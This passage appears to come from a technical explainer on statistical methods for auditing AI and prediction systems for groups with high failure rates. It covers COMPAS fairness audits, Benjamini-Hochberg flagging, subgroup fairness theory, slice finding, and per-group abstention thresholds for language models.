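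A simplified version of the method measures the shift in the weights by ordinary squared distance and is much faster. With 4,000 cases and ten groups, a full simulation took about two seconds, compared with 50 minutes for the bootstrap and 28 minutes for the original version. Neither version helps with a group that has no failures, because reweighting cases that all succeeded always gives a failure rate of zero.

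Both papers apply their methods to Northpointe's claim. Among 2,525 Black and white defendants labeled high-risk, Cherian and Candès conclude with 90% confidence that the labels were right at least 1.87 percentage points more often for Black defendants. They then compare every Black subgroup with white defendants, bounding all the differences in how often the labels were right at once. The results support Northpointe's claim for several subgroups but not all, and the labels tended to be right more often for younger men.

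Tang and colleagues report a 95% interval of 1.8 to 5.8 points for the same difference, from 2,174 defendants. This seems too narrow. If about 60% of the labels were right, the margin would be 4.1 points on each side even with an equal split between the two groups, and the interval would include zero. The reported margin of 2.0 points is about what 2,174 defendants would give if the rate for white defendants were known exactly, but Tang and colleagues estimate that rate from the data.

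Tang and colleagues also use "certify" in a weaker sense, certifying a program as fair when their interval for the disparity includes zero. If a group has only 25 people with a high-risk label, and 60% of the labels are right, the margin of error is about 19 points, so even a true gap of 15 points would pass about two times in three. Under this rule, auditors with less data certify more programs. Cherian and Candès require the auditor to show that the disparity is within a limit, which takes more data.

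### Flagging with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure

To flag groups, Cherian and Candès first compute a p-value for each one, here for the hypothesis that its false positive rate is at most 5 points above the average. They estimate the standard error with the bootstrap. If a group's rate is 12 points above average with a standard error of 2.5, it is 2.8 standard errors above the 5-point limit, and the p-value is 0.0026.

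They then apply the procedure that Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published in 1995, which works as follows for m groups and a false discovery rate of α.

1. Put the p-values in order, smallest first.
2. Compare the k-th smallest with k·α/m.
3. Find the largest k for which the p-value is at or below that threshold.
4. Flag the groups with the k smallest p-values.

Suppose an audit of twelve groups gives the p-values 0.0005, 0.003, 0.009, 0.013, 0.02 and 0.04, and six more above 0.1. At 5%, the thresholds for the first six are:

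| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0005 | 0.0042 | 0.0042 | 0.0042 |
| 2 | 0.003 | 0.0042 | 0.0045 | 0.0083 |
| 3 | 0.009 | 0.0042 | 0.0050 | 0.0125 |
| 4 | 0.013 | 0.0042 | 0.0056 | 0.0167 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.0042 | 0.0063 | 0.0208 |
| 6 | 0.04 | 0.0042 | 0.0071 | 0.0250 |

Bonferroni and Holm flag two groups, and Benjamini-Hochberg flags five. At the 10% level that Cherian and Candès use for COMPAS, Benjamini-Hochberg would also flag the sixth. With the p-values sorted from smallest to largest, it flags every group up to the last one that passes its threshold, while Holm stops at the first that fails. If the third p-value were 0.0128, it would exceed its threshold of 0.0125, but Benjamini-Hochberg would still flag that group because the fifth passes.

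A rough argument shows why the false discovery rate stays at or below α. If the procedure flags R of the m groups, every flagged group has a p-value of at most R·α/m. A group that doesn't deserve a flag has a p-value that low with probability at most R·α/m. There are at most m such groups, so we expect at most about R·α false flags, which is a fraction α of all R flags. This argument treats R as fixed, but R depends on the p-values, so the full proof needs a condition on how the p-values depend on each other. Independence is enough, and so is a form of positive dependence in which a higher p-value for one group that doesn't deserve a flag never makes high p-values for the other groups less likely.

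Cherian and Candès show that overlapping groups meet the second condition, at least in large samples, if each outcome is either a success or a failure and the target is known. This is because a failure by someone who belongs to two groups raises both groups' failure rates, and a success lowers both. With graded scores, one person's result can raise one group's average and lower the other's. Tang and colleagues prove their version only for groups that don't overlap, which leaves out most audits of combined attributes.

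The COMPAS audit doesn't quite meet the condition, because the average false positive rate comes from the same data. Cherian and Candès expect the procedure to work anyway. They tested it on Californian census data with programs that predict income. In three flagging tasks, two of which violated the assumptions, the false discovery rate was well below the 10% limit at every sample size. An auditor who wants a guarantee under any dependence can divide α by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, which is about 3.1 for twelve groups. Doing so leaves one flag in the example above.

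### The groups flagged

Among Black defendants, the audit flagged mainly the younger ones for false positive rates more than 5 points above average. It also flagged nearly every group under 25, regardless of race or sex, so youth seems to account for part of the disparity ProPublica found.

Comparing a group with the average makes large groups harder to flag. If a group has a share w of the cases and a rate r, and everyone else has a rate s, the group's rate differs from the average by (1 − w)(r − s). The rate of a group with half the cases must therefore be more than 10 points above everyone else's to be more than 5 points above the average.

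The audit flagged three groups as having a positive predictive value at least 5 points below average: women, women under 25, and white women under 25. Each group contains the next, so the three flags may reflect a single finding. Tang and colleagues set a limit of 1 point and flagged women under 25 and white people over 45 as below average. They also flagged Black men under 25 as having a higher value than white defendants, which means the program's high-risk labels were right more often for these men.

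### Why certificates need stricter control

Cherian and Candès justify the weaker guarantee for flags on the grounds that a false flag leads to an investigation, which can correct it, whereas after a false certificate people may stop looking, and the group's members are harmed.

The false discovery rate is also an average over all certificates, so it can stay low despite a few wrong certificates if many others are easy to get right. Suppose an auditor tests 100 independent groups for certification at the 5% level. Some groups are exactly at the limit and shouldn't be certified, and the rest are so far within it that they always are.

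| Groups at the limit | False discovery rate with Benjamini-Hochberg | Chance of at least one false certificate, Benjamini-Hochberg | The same, Holm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.25% | 22% | 5% |
| 20 | 1% | 56% | 5% |
| 50 | 2.5% | 73% | 5% |

In every row the false discovery rate is far below the procedure's guaranteed limit of 5%, but the chance of at least one false certificate is large. The false certificates also go to the worst groups, which are the ones an audit is meant to find.

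Flags have a related weakness, because every clearly bad group in the audit raises the p-value threshold for flagging the doubtful ones. In the example with twelve p-values, adding twenty groups with tiny p-values would be enough to flag the sixth group, at 0.04, although nothing about that group has changed. Nested groups can have the same effect unintentionally. With 48 groups at the 10% level, a single flagged group needs a p-value of 0.002, but if ten groups qualify, as they might when most groups under 25 do, the threshold for all of them is 0.02.

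### The cost of a missed flag

The case for lenient flags can go further than Cherian and Candès take it. Someone the program wrongly labels high-risk may face a harsher decision in court, and this continues if the audit misses the problem. Controlling the false discovery rate limits false flags but not missed problems. European drug regulators consider corrections for multiple testing counterproductive when the aim is to notice side effects.

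Any correction reduces power. Suppose the limit for the false positive rate is 35% and a group's true rate is 45%. The auditor needs about 145 group members who did not reoffend to have an 80% chance of flagging the group with a single uncorrected test at the 5% level. With a Bonferroni correction for 48 groups, the auditor needs about 360. The number for Benjamini-Hochberg falls between these, depending on how many other groups have small p-values.

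Debelak (2026), in *FairTree*, measured how quickly power falls for small groups. FairTree is a program that searches for groups with unusual errors instead of starting from a fixed list. To test age, for example, it needs no age brackets. It sorts the cases by age and keeps a running total of each error minus the average error. If the system does equally well at every age, the total stays close to zero. If the total moves too far from zero, the program splits the cases at the age where it was furthest away and repeats the search in each part. It applies a Bonferroni correction for the number of attributes it tests.

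In simulations without any real difference, FairTree falsely reported one 2% to 4.6% of the time, within its 5% limit. Another simulation used 500 cases and kept the difference fixed while varying the size of the affected group. FairTree detected the difference 99.9% of the time when the group had 250 members, 90.8% with 100, and 31.5% with 50. A second version of FairTree, which tests for differences by randomly shuffling the group labels, detected it 19.2% of the time with 50 members. An auditor who assumes that unflagged groups have no difference will therefore be wrong most often about the smallest groups.

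FairTree can also flag the wrong attribute. Debelak simulated an essay-grading system that penalised one topic, with boys and girls preferring different topics. FairTree identified the topic in only 66% of runs. An audit of defendants could confuse race and age in a similar way.

Auditors who worry more about missed flags can choose a higher false discovery rate, or skip the correction and treat the result as a list for follow-up. Testing 48 groups at 5% produces at most 2.4 false flags on average, a manageable number of extra investigations. But auditors shouldn't publish the list as a set of findings, because the chance of at least one false flag could be as high as 91% if the tests were independent.

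### Intervals for groups chosen after looking

Audit reports usually give the rates of the flagged groups, and ordinary confidence intervals for those rates are misleading. Suppose 48 groups of 100 people all have a true rate of 30%. The highest observed rate is typically around 40%, with an ordinary 95% interval from about 31% to 50%. If the auditor reports only that group, the interval misses the true rate about 70% of the time.

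In 2005, Benjamini and Daniel Yekutieli proposed a remedy that controls the *false coverage rate*, the expected fraction of reported intervals that miss their true values. If an auditor looks at m groups and reports R of them, giving each reported group an interval with error probability R·α/m keeps this rate at α for most simple ways of choosing the groups, under dependence conditions similar to those for Benjamini-Hochberg.

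With five of twelve groups reported, each interval has a confidence level of 97.9% and a margin of 2.31 standard errors, compared with 1.96 for an ordinary interval and 2.87 for a simultaneous Bonferroni interval. If the auditor reports only the worst-looking group, the formula gives the full Bonferroni correction. One-sided lower bounds at confidence level 1 − R·α/m also agree with the Benjamini-Hochberg flags. A flagged group has a p-value of at most R·α/m, so its bound is never below the limit.

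The false coverage rate is too weak for certificates, for the same reason as the false discovery rate. Suppose eleven of twelve groups have no failures in 1,000 prompts each, and the developer reports upper bounds for only those eleven. Controlling the false coverage rate at 5% allows each bound an error probability of 11/12 of 5%. Each bound is then 0.31%, almost the same as with no correction, while the simultaneous bound is 0.55%. With simultaneous bounds, the developer can also choose which groups to report after seeing the results, because if all twelve bounds are right, so is any subset.

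### Comparisons that share the same cases

Comparisons between AI systems overlap even more than the COMPAS groups, because every comparison uses the same questions. Arawjo gives the example of eight models with five prompts each, which makes 40 combinations and 780 possible comparisons. The usual corrections are too strict for these comparisons. Arawjo's software package, *evalstats*, chooses a correction automatically, based on simulations with 15 to 100 cases. It uses the Šidák correction for simultaneous intervals and one of two refinements of Holm's procedure for p-values.

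One refinement of Holm's procedure, by Juliet Shaffer, uses the logical relations between hypotheses. With three models there are three pairs to compare. If models A and B differ, model C can't be equal to both, so at most one of the other two hypotheses of equality can be true. After rejecting the first hypothesis, the tester can therefore compare the next p-value with 5% instead of Holm's 2.5%.

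The other, by Joseph Romano and Michael Wolf, goes through the comparisons in order, as Holm's procedure does, but takes each threshold from the largest deviation among the remaining comparisons in resampled data. It combines Holm's steps with the idea behind Cherian and Candès's bounds. Arawjo recommends it only with at least 30 cases, because it is unstable with fewer.

Shaffer's method doesn't help a tester who compares each group with a fixed limit, because rejecting one hypothesis doesn't determine whether any other is true. Romano and Wolf's method does help in this case, most of all when the groups overlap heavily.

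## Groups that were not listed in advance

The COMPAS auditors had to list their groups before they could test them. A program can treat every listed group equally and still treat a combination of two groups very badly. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018) gives an example. In a population with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women, a program gives a positive decision to every Black man and every white woman, and to nobody else. Men, women, Black people and white people each get a positive decision 50% of the time, but Black women and white men never get one.

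If the positive decision is a mistake, such as a high-risk label for someone who won't reoffend, these rates are failure rates. A pooled model that only adds the effects of race and sex would estimate 50% for all four groups.

Checking every pair of attributes can still miss groups with high failure rates. Suppose people have three independent yes/no attributes, each true of half the population, and a system fails whenever an odd number of them are true. Every group defined by one or two attributes has a failure rate of 50%, but the eight groups defined by all three have rates of 0% or 100%. The number of groups also triples with each added attribute, because the attribute can be true, false or unspecified in a group's definition. Ten attributes give 59,049 groups, and 18 give about 387 million.

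### Weighting a group's disparity by its size

Kearns and colleagues' definition of *subgroup fairness* sets one limit, γ, for every group in a chosen collection:

(group's share) × |group's rate − overall rate| ≤ γ

The rate can be the rate of positive decisions or the false positive rate. For the false positive rate, the group's share is the fraction of the whole population that belongs to the group and shouldn't get a positive decision.

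With γ at 0.5%, the rate of a group that makes up 10% of the population can differ from the overall rate by up to 5 points. The limit is 50 points for a group with a 1% share, and there is no limit for a group with a share below 0.5%. In the hospital data on diabetes, six of the 5,000 patients were Hispanic women over 80, so a program could fail on all of them and still meet the definition. Kearns and colleagues acknowledge that the definition lets an auditor ignore small groups.

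They accept this because estimation requires some such allowance. An auditor can estimate the weighted disparity by averaging over the whole sample, counting everyone outside the group as zero, so the estimate is at least as precise for a small group as for a large one. An estimate of the unweighted rate can use only the group's own cases. Cherian and Candès multiplied by group shares in their bootstrap for a similar reason.

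### Why the sample needn't grow with the number of groups

Suppose an auditor wants to know, for every group, what fraction of all cases both belong to the group and are failures. Each estimate should be within one percentage point, and all of them should hold together with 95% confidence. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages, together with the union bound, shows that for m groups it is enough to have

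n = ln(2m/0.05) / (2 × 0.01²)

The required sample is about 18,400 cases for one group and about 117,000 for all 387 million combinations of 18 attributes, which is 6.4 times as many. The sample grows only in proportion to the number of attributes, even though each added attribute at least doubles the number of groups.

A continuous attribute such as age allows infinitely many groups, so an auditor instead counts the different subsets of the sample that the groups can pick out. If the groups are age ranges and the sample contains 100 people of different ages, there are 5,051 such subsets, including the empty one. With no restriction on the groups, there would be about 10^30.

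Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis introduced a measure of this, the *VC dimension* of a collection of groups. It is the size of the largest set of people from which the groups can pick out every possible subset. For age ranges it is two. A range can contain either, both or neither of two people of different ages, but no range contains the youngest and oldest of three people without the one in between. If each group consists of everyone whose weighted sum of d attributes exceeds a threshold, and the weights and threshold can vary between groups, the VC dimension is d + 1.

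If the collection of groups has VC dimension V, the groups pick out at most on the order of n^V different subsets of n cases, and the auditor can apply the union bound to those subsets. Because the subsets depend on the sample, the full proof also compares the sample with an imaginary second one. Ignoring a logarithmic factor, the auditor needs roughly V/ε² cases for a precision of ε, even with infinitely many groups. The bootstrap from the COMPAS audit also works for infinite collections like these.

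### Why finding the worst group is hard

Even with enough data, an auditor may not be able to find the group with the largest disparity. Kearns and colleagues prove that this search is about as hard as a well-known problem in machine learning.

Suppose a program gives positive decisions to half the population, and to 60% of a group that makes up 20% of it. The rate for everyone else is then 47.5%. Someone who guesses "positive" for members of the group and "negative" for everyone else is right 54% of the time. When the overall rate is 50%, the accuracy of this guess is 50% plus twice the weighted disparity, which is the group's share of the population times the gap between its rate and the overall rate. Finding a badly treated group is therefore equivalent to finding a rule that predicts the program's decisions better than chance.

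Learning theorists call the search for such a rule *weak agnostic learning*. "Agnostic" means that no rule in the collection has to be perfect, and "weak" means that any rule noticeably better than chance will do. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no fast algorithm can solve this problem on all data, even if the groups are only combinations of yes/no attributes. A computer can check 387 million combinations one by one, but 60 attributes give about 4 × 10^28, which is too many to check.

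Later results are mixed. *Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness* (Hsu, Huang and Juba, 2024) assumes that the attributes follow a normal distribution and gives an efficient approximate method for groups defined by a weighted sum of attributes with a threshold of exactly zero. If the threshold can take any value, no efficient method can guarantee a useful audit, under cryptographic assumptions. *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (2026) describes slow progress on very large collections of groups and much better progress on collections small enough to list.

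These results cover the worst case, and ordinary learning methods often do well on real data. The auditor can check any bad group that such a method finds, but a bad group may exist even if the method finds none. Heuristic searches are therefore much better for flagging bad groups than for certifying that there are none.

### An experiment on 1,994 communities

Kearns and colleagues used data on 1,994 American communities to predict which were among the 30% with the most violent crime. They defined groups by weighted sums of 18 attributes, mostly about race, such as the percentage of Black residents or of Hispanic police officers.

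Training is a game between two algorithms. In each round, a learner searches for the most accurate prediction rule, with a penalty for unfairness to the groups flagged so far, and an auditor searches for the group with the largest weighted disparity in false positives. Both use ordinary linear regression in place of an exact search, which is computationally hard. Most runs stabilized after 6,000 to 8,000 rounds.

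The results traded accuracy against fairness, ranging from errors on about 21% of communities with no measured unfairness to errors on 12% with a weighted disparity of 0.025. A disparity of 0.025 allows a 25-percentage-point difference in the false positive rate for a group whose low-crime communities make up 10% of all communities. Always predicting low crime would give errors on 30% of communities.

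"No measured unfairness" means only that the regression found none. Kearns and colleagues also measured everything on their training data, treating the 1,994 communities as the whole population. With that many cases, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees an estimate only to within 3 percentage points, even for a single group, so differences of 2.5 points or less might not carry over to other communities.

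The same researchers ran more experiments in *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018). Programs trained to be fair on each single attribute remained substantially unfair to groups defined by combinations of attributes, so the problem in the opening example does occur in practice. Large improvements in fairness reduced accuracy only a little.

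### Why no test can cover every group

The cases on which a system fails form a group with a 100% failure rate. Kearns and colleagues point out that one could accuse any imperfect program of being unfair to the people it misclassifies. Suppose a language model always fails on a particular 0.01% of prompts. A test with 1,000 random prompts has a 90% chance of including none of them, and a larger test can't rule out an even smaller group on which the model always fails.

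*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) proves a precise version of this. In its example, a doctor tells each patient a range for how much a drug will lower their blood pressure, and the range should be right 95% of the time. If this holds only on average, the ranges could be wrong for every patient under 25. Earlier researchers had shown that no method can guarantee 95% for each individual patient without assumptions about the data, unless its ranges are infinitely wide.

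Barber and colleagues therefore ask for a weaker guarantee, 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of patients. By the ε/w inequality, ranges that are right 99.5% of the time overall meet it. But if blood pressure changes follow a normal distribution, these ranges have to be 43% wider than ordinary 95% ranges, and 78% wider to extend the guarantee to groups as small as 1%.

Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do essentially better without assumptions. The rough reason is that a group could include every patient whose range is wrong. If those patients are 1% of the population and the group is 10%, the group's error rate is 10%, twice what the guarantee allows. The group has to be defined by patients' characteristics, not their results, but if no two patients are exactly alike, characteristics can be used to pick out almost any set of people.

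Researchers have tried two ways around this. One is to assume more about the data. *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (2025) mentions a method that assumes the prediction errors follow a mixture of distributions. The other is to restrict the groups, for example to people similar to a given patient.

Barber and colleagues use the VC dimension to show how much the groups must be restricted. If it is at least 2n + 2, where n is the number of patients in the data, a slightly stronger version of the guarantee again requires ranges as wide as for arbitrary groups. With 1,000 patients, this happens for weighted sums of 2,001 or more attributes, which is realistic for genetic data. If the VC dimension is far below δn/ln²(n), where δ is the smallest group share, the ranges can be nearly as narrow as if the tester knew the true distribution of errors in every group. For weighted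 sums of 18 attributes, the VC dimension is 19. With a smallest share of 10%, δn/ln²(n) is about 12 for 10,000 patients and 524 for a million. The theorem leaves a constant unspecified, so these numbers are only a rough guide.

### The worst part of the population above a given size

In *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024) restrict the groups by size and by the attributes that define them. The tester chooses the attributes, such as age, race and medical history, and a minimum share w of the population. The aim is to find the highest average failure rate in any group that makes up at least w of the population and whose membership depends only on those attributes.

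The answer is the average failure rate over the worst fraction w of the population, with people ranked by the failure rate for their combination of attributes. Suppose a system has a failure rate of 30% for 2% of the population, 10% for another 8%, and 1% for the remaining 90%. Its overall failure rate is 2.3%. The last column shows the limit implied by this overall rate alone.

| Smallest share considered | Failure rate of the worst part | Limit from the overall rate alone |
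|---|---|---|
| 2% | 30% | 100% |
| 5% | 18% | 46% |
| 10% | 14% | 23% |
| 20% | 7.5% | 11.5% |

The tester can also set an acceptable failure rate and find the smallest share at which the worst part still meets it. With an acceptable rate of 10%, the smallest share here is about 14%. Li and colleagues call this share a certificate of robustness.

In practice, the tester has to estimate the failure rate for each combination of attributes. Li and colleagues split the data into two parts. They fit a model on one part to predict failures from the attributes. On the other part, they select the people with the highest predictions and use the observed failures to correct the average prediction. They then swap the parts and average the results.

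This estimate can be too low if the model predicts failures badly. Apart from sampling error, it is the true failure rate of the people the model picked, which cannot exceed the rate of the worst group of the same size. Li and colleagues' guarantees include a term for this error, but they divide everything by w, so the possible error is 20 times as large for the worst 5% as for the whole population. Their certificate is therefore weaker than an exact bound for a listed group.

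One test of the method used 4,788 patients taking warfarin, a blood thinner whose correct dose can vary tenfold between patients. Four dosing models had similar average errors. For all four, the error on the worst 5% of patients, about 240 people, was up to six times the average. Linear regression, the simplest model, did as well as the others on these patients.

Another experiment compared four classifiers of land use in satellite photographs. All four were right on about 60% of photographs from before 2014, but one, based on the image model CLIP, did much better than the others on the worst-performing parts of the population. It was the most accurate on photographs from 2016 to 2018, at 56% overall and 38% in Africa, compared with 51–53% and 31–33% for the others. Choosing by average loss on the older photographs would have picked a different model. This is encouraging, but it is a single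 comparison of four models.

### A group that a radiologist found after the test

Methods that use recorded attributes can't find a group if nobody recorded what its members have in common. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) describe such a case in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. They tested a program that looks for 14 conditions in chest X-rays. It scored 0.87 for collapsed lungs, about the same as a published result. This score is the chance that the program rates a random X-ray with the condition above a random one without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

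A radiologist then looked through the program's mistakes and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed were in patients without a chest drain, the tube used to treat the condition. The dataset didn't record drains, so the radiologist labelled them by hand. The score was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without. In the test data, 80% of the patients with collapsed lungs had a drain, so the overall score mostly reflected patients already treated. The program did worse on untreated patients, who needed it most because an untreated collapsed lung can be fatal.

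In another test, a program found 98.1% of 643 hip fractures but only about 90% of the 38 subtle ones. If it missed four of the subtle fractures, the upper confidence bound on its miss rate for them is about 22%, and correcting for having looked at several types would raise that bound.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues consider three ways to find such groups. Experts can label every relevant subtype in advance, but they may leave out an important one. Someone can study the errors, as the radiologist did, but may overlook a rare pattern. A computer can also sort the images into clusters, using the program's internal representation, and compare error rates between clusters. For collapsed lungs, 17% of the images in the cluster with the most errors showed drains, compared with 84% in the cluster with the fewest. On X-rays of bones and joints, clustering didn't separate the known groups.

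According to *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026), a more basic weakness of clustering is that the network's internal representation may not capture differences in how a hospital took the image, even if they cause errors, because training teaches the network to ignore details that are irrelevant to its task.

### Searching in one sample and checking in another

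*BehaviorBox* (2025) calls the automatic search for failing groups *slice finding*. The search helps diagnose problems, but it also finds groups whose failure rates look high only by chance. *CB-SLICE* (2026) judges its results mainly by whether each group it finds consists mostly of one known kind of failure, which doesn't test whether the group's failure rate will be as high on new cases.

Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, propose a procedure called JANUS for finding groups with unusually high error rates. The tester starts with a list of yes/no properties, such as whether a question is long, and splits the test cases in two. In the first half, JANUS compares the error rates of cases with and without each property. To see how large a difference chance can produce, it shuffles the yes/no labels among the cases and compares again. It then tests the properties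 with unusually large differences on the second half. JANUS reports a property only if the same side still has the higher error rate there and the difference is at least ten percentage points.

JANUS was tested on Claude Haiku 4.5, which had to find codes in documents full of tables and answered 102 of 160 questions correctly. The largest difference in accuracy was between questions that need three lookups in the tables and questions that need one, at 67 percentage points in the first half of the data and 48 in the second. JANUS confirmed six properties, five of them related to long lookups. The three with the largest differences in the first half had smaller ones in the second, and the other three had larger ones, as would be expected if luck had influenced the first ranking. On samples from two public benchmarks, an existing search program called SliceLine found groups with high error rates,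 but JANUS confirmed none of the properties on its own list.

Checking the selected properties on the second half of the data makes false reports much rarer. In simulations with no real pattern, JANUS selected at least one false property in 10% to 23% of searches, and 3% to 9% still had one after the check. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure did better, with 5% to 7% before the check and about 1.5% after it, so shuffling the labels doesn't seem to improve on standard methods. With only 55 to 80 cases in each half, JANUS also missed most real patterns. It confirmed a true difference of 15 points less than 10% of the time, and the difference had to be 36 to 47 points for JANUS to confirm it about 80% of the time.

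Separate data matter even more for certificates. Suppose a model fails on ten of 1,000 prompts, and a search program finds a description that fits all ten failures and 90 other prompts. The model fails on none of the other 900 prompts, so the usual formula gives an upper bound of 0.33% on the failure rate for prompts that don't fit the description. But the program chose the description because it fit the failures. If the true failure rate is 1% everywhere, the bound is wrong, and a flexible enough search will produce a similarly wrong bound every time. If the tester fixes the description before drawing fresh prompts, the ordinary exact bound applies to those prompts.

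Splitting the data loosens the bound less than one might expect. Suppose the tester picked a group from 387 million combinations of attributes, and none of its 1,000 cases was a failure.

| Method | Cases behind the bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni correction for all 387 million groups | 1,000 | 2.3% |
| Search in one half, bound for the one chosen group in the other | 500 | 0.60% |
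| The same, with simultaneous bounds for ten chosen groups | 500 each | 1.05% |

For a single chosen group with no failures in either half, splitting the data evenly gives a smaller upper bound on the failure rate than Bonferroni if there are more than 20 candidates. With a short list, such as the twelve hazards of AILuminate, using all the data and correcting for every group is better.

Testers of language models can often avoid splitting the data by writing new prompts that fit the group's description. But those prompts have to resemble the ones in the group that the system will actually receive, and a tester who has just read the old failures may write prompts too similar to them.

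## A language model that may decline to answer

When a test finds a group on which a language model fails too often, the developer can let the model decline questions it will probably get wrong. The relevant failure rate is then the error rate among the questions the model answers. Answering a smaller share of questions usually lowers this rate, and the share has to shrink further when the limit on this rate must hold for every group and not just on average.

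*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for this, HG-CRC, and tests it on multiple-choice questions. A language model gives each option a probability and picks the most likely one. The uncertainty score is the negative logarithm of that option's probability, so a low score means the model is confident. The model answers only if the score is at or below a threshold.

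The simplest version uses one global threshold. The developer tries 100 thresholds on a calibration set of held-out questions with known answers. For each threshold, the developer counts the errors among the questions the model would answer and computes the exact Clopper-Pearson upper bound on the error rate. Salem and colleagues limit the error rate to 10%, set the error probability at 5%, and use the loosest threshold whose bound is within the limit.

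A global threshold limits only the average error rate over all answers, so the error rate on a group of hard questions can still be far above 10%.

### Thresholds on a tree of groups

HG-CRC gives each group its own threshold, in five steps.

1. Arrange the groups in a tree. The root contains all questions, the next level divides them by subject, and the lowest level divides each subject into easy, medium and hard questions.
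2. Divide the 5% error probability equally among the nodes of the tree.
3. Start with the lowest nodes. For each, use the loosest threshold whose upper bound, at the reduced error probability, is within 10%. A node where no threshold passes stays uncertified.
4. Move up one level. Remove the questions that the lower thresholds already answer, and find a threshold for the rest in the same way.
5. For a new question, try the most specific node first. If it is uncertified or the score is above its threshold, try the next node up. If no node accepts the question, decline.

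Step 4 matters because the lower nodes take the easy questions. A threshold calibrated on all questions would be too loose for the harder ones that reach the root.

Step 2 needs the division because the developer uses the same data to set the thresholds and to check them, so each of the five nodes has its own chance of getting a threshold that is too loose. If that chance is 5% for each node, the chance that at least one threshold is too loose could be as high as 25%. An all-must-pass test of a finished system needs no such correction to show that every group is below its limit, because whether each group exceeds its limit is fixed before the test begins. A developer could therefore avoid the correction by setting the thresholds on one set of questions and running an all-must-pass test of the finished system on another.

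### The smallest group that can be certified

A node can pass only if the calibration set contains enough of its questions. A node needs the fewest questions when the model answers all of them correctly, and the zero-failure formula gives that minimum for a limit of 10%.

| Nodes in the tree | Error probability per node | Correct answers needed, with no errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no correction) | 5% | 29 |
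| 5 | 1% | 44 |
| 15 | 0.33% | 55 |
| 58 (a root and 57 subjects) | 0.086% | 67 |

Salem and colleagues leave out groups with fewer than 30 calibration questions. That cutoff is about right without the correction but too low with it. With five nodes, 30 correct answers out of 30 give an upper bound of 14.2% on the error rate. A group needs at least 44 questions to be certified if every answer is correct, and at least 64 if one is wrong. A group of 30 to 43 questions can therefore never be certified, but it still counts as a node, which makes the test stricter for all the others.

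One of their experiments illustrates the minimum. They calibrated a single threshold for Llama-3.1-8B on different numbers of questions from a new dataset. With 25 calibration questions, the model could answer none of the new questions. With 50 it answered 28% of them, with 100 it answered 56%, and with 500 it answered 70%.

### Fewer errors and far fewer answers

The main experiments used three small open models, Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B, and two sets of questions. ARC Challenge has 1,172 school science questions with four options each. MMLU-Pro is harder, with ten options per question and 57 subjects by Salem and colleagues' count. In each of 500 trials, Salem and colleagues split the questions at random, calibrated on one half and tested on the other. A trial counts as a violation if more than 10% of the answers the model gives in the test half are wrong.

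ARC has only one subject, so its tree has five nodes: all questions, science (the same questions) and three difficulty levels. The levels come from the model's own uncertainty scores, and the third of questions with the highest scores counts as hard.

| Model on ARC | Questions answered, global threshold | Questions answered, HG-CRC | Error rate, global | Error rate, HG-CRC | Violations, global | Violations, HG-CRC |
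|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 84.9% | 47.8% | 7.0% | 1.8% | 11.0% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.5% | 47.5% | 6.7% | 2.0% | 9.0% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 29.4% | 8.4% | 5.4% | 2.5% | 9.4% | 3.0% |

HG-CRC's answer rate is 37 percentage points lower with Qwen and 22 points lower with Llama. Its error rates are far below the 10% limit, so it declines many questions that a better method could answer within that limit. About 10.6 of Qwen's 37 points come from dividing the error probability by five. The rest come from the tree, because correct answers to easy questions can no longer make up for errors on hard ones.

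With five nodes, the correction had no visible effect on violations. Without it, Qwen answered 58.4% of the questions and still had no violations in 500 trials. On MMLU-Pro, where the tree is much larger, violations occurred in 0.6% of trials with the correction and 14.0% without it. But the model answered at most about 2% of the questions in that comparison, so the result is weak evidence about a system that answers enough questions to be useful.

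MMLU-Pro was mostly too hard for these models. Qwen and Gemma got more than 56% of the questions wrong and had to decline almost all questions. Llama answered 9.1% of the questions with a global threshold and 2.7% with HG-CRC, and its worst group still exceeded the limit by 1.4 points.

HG-CRC limits errors but doesn't control how declined questions are spread across groups. A group with more errors gets fewer answers, and a small group may get none because it has too few calibration questions. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) criticises confidence-based abstention for this effect on small subgroups. A group's error rate can also be zero because the model answered none of its questions, so developers should report the share of questions answered next to every error rate.

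### When the questions get harder

Salem and colleagues also tested a change in the mix of groups, calibrating on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions and testing on 50% hard, 33% medium and 17% easy ones. With a global threshold, the overall error rate exceeded 10% in 47% of trials for Qwen, 32% for Llama and 15% for Gemma.

Separate thresholds for the three difficulty levels reduced this to 0%, 0% and 11%. This version had no tree and no correction, so the experiment supports per-group thresholds in general but doesn't test HG-CRC itself. If every group's error rate is within the limit, the average is too, whatever the mix of groups.

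The difficulty levels in this test depend on the same score as the threshold, which could make a global threshold look worse than it is. Salem and colleagues therefore repeated the test with difficulty levels taken from a different model's scores. In the repeated test, the global threshold broke the limit in 31% to 39% of trials, and the separate thresholds did so in 2% to 7%.

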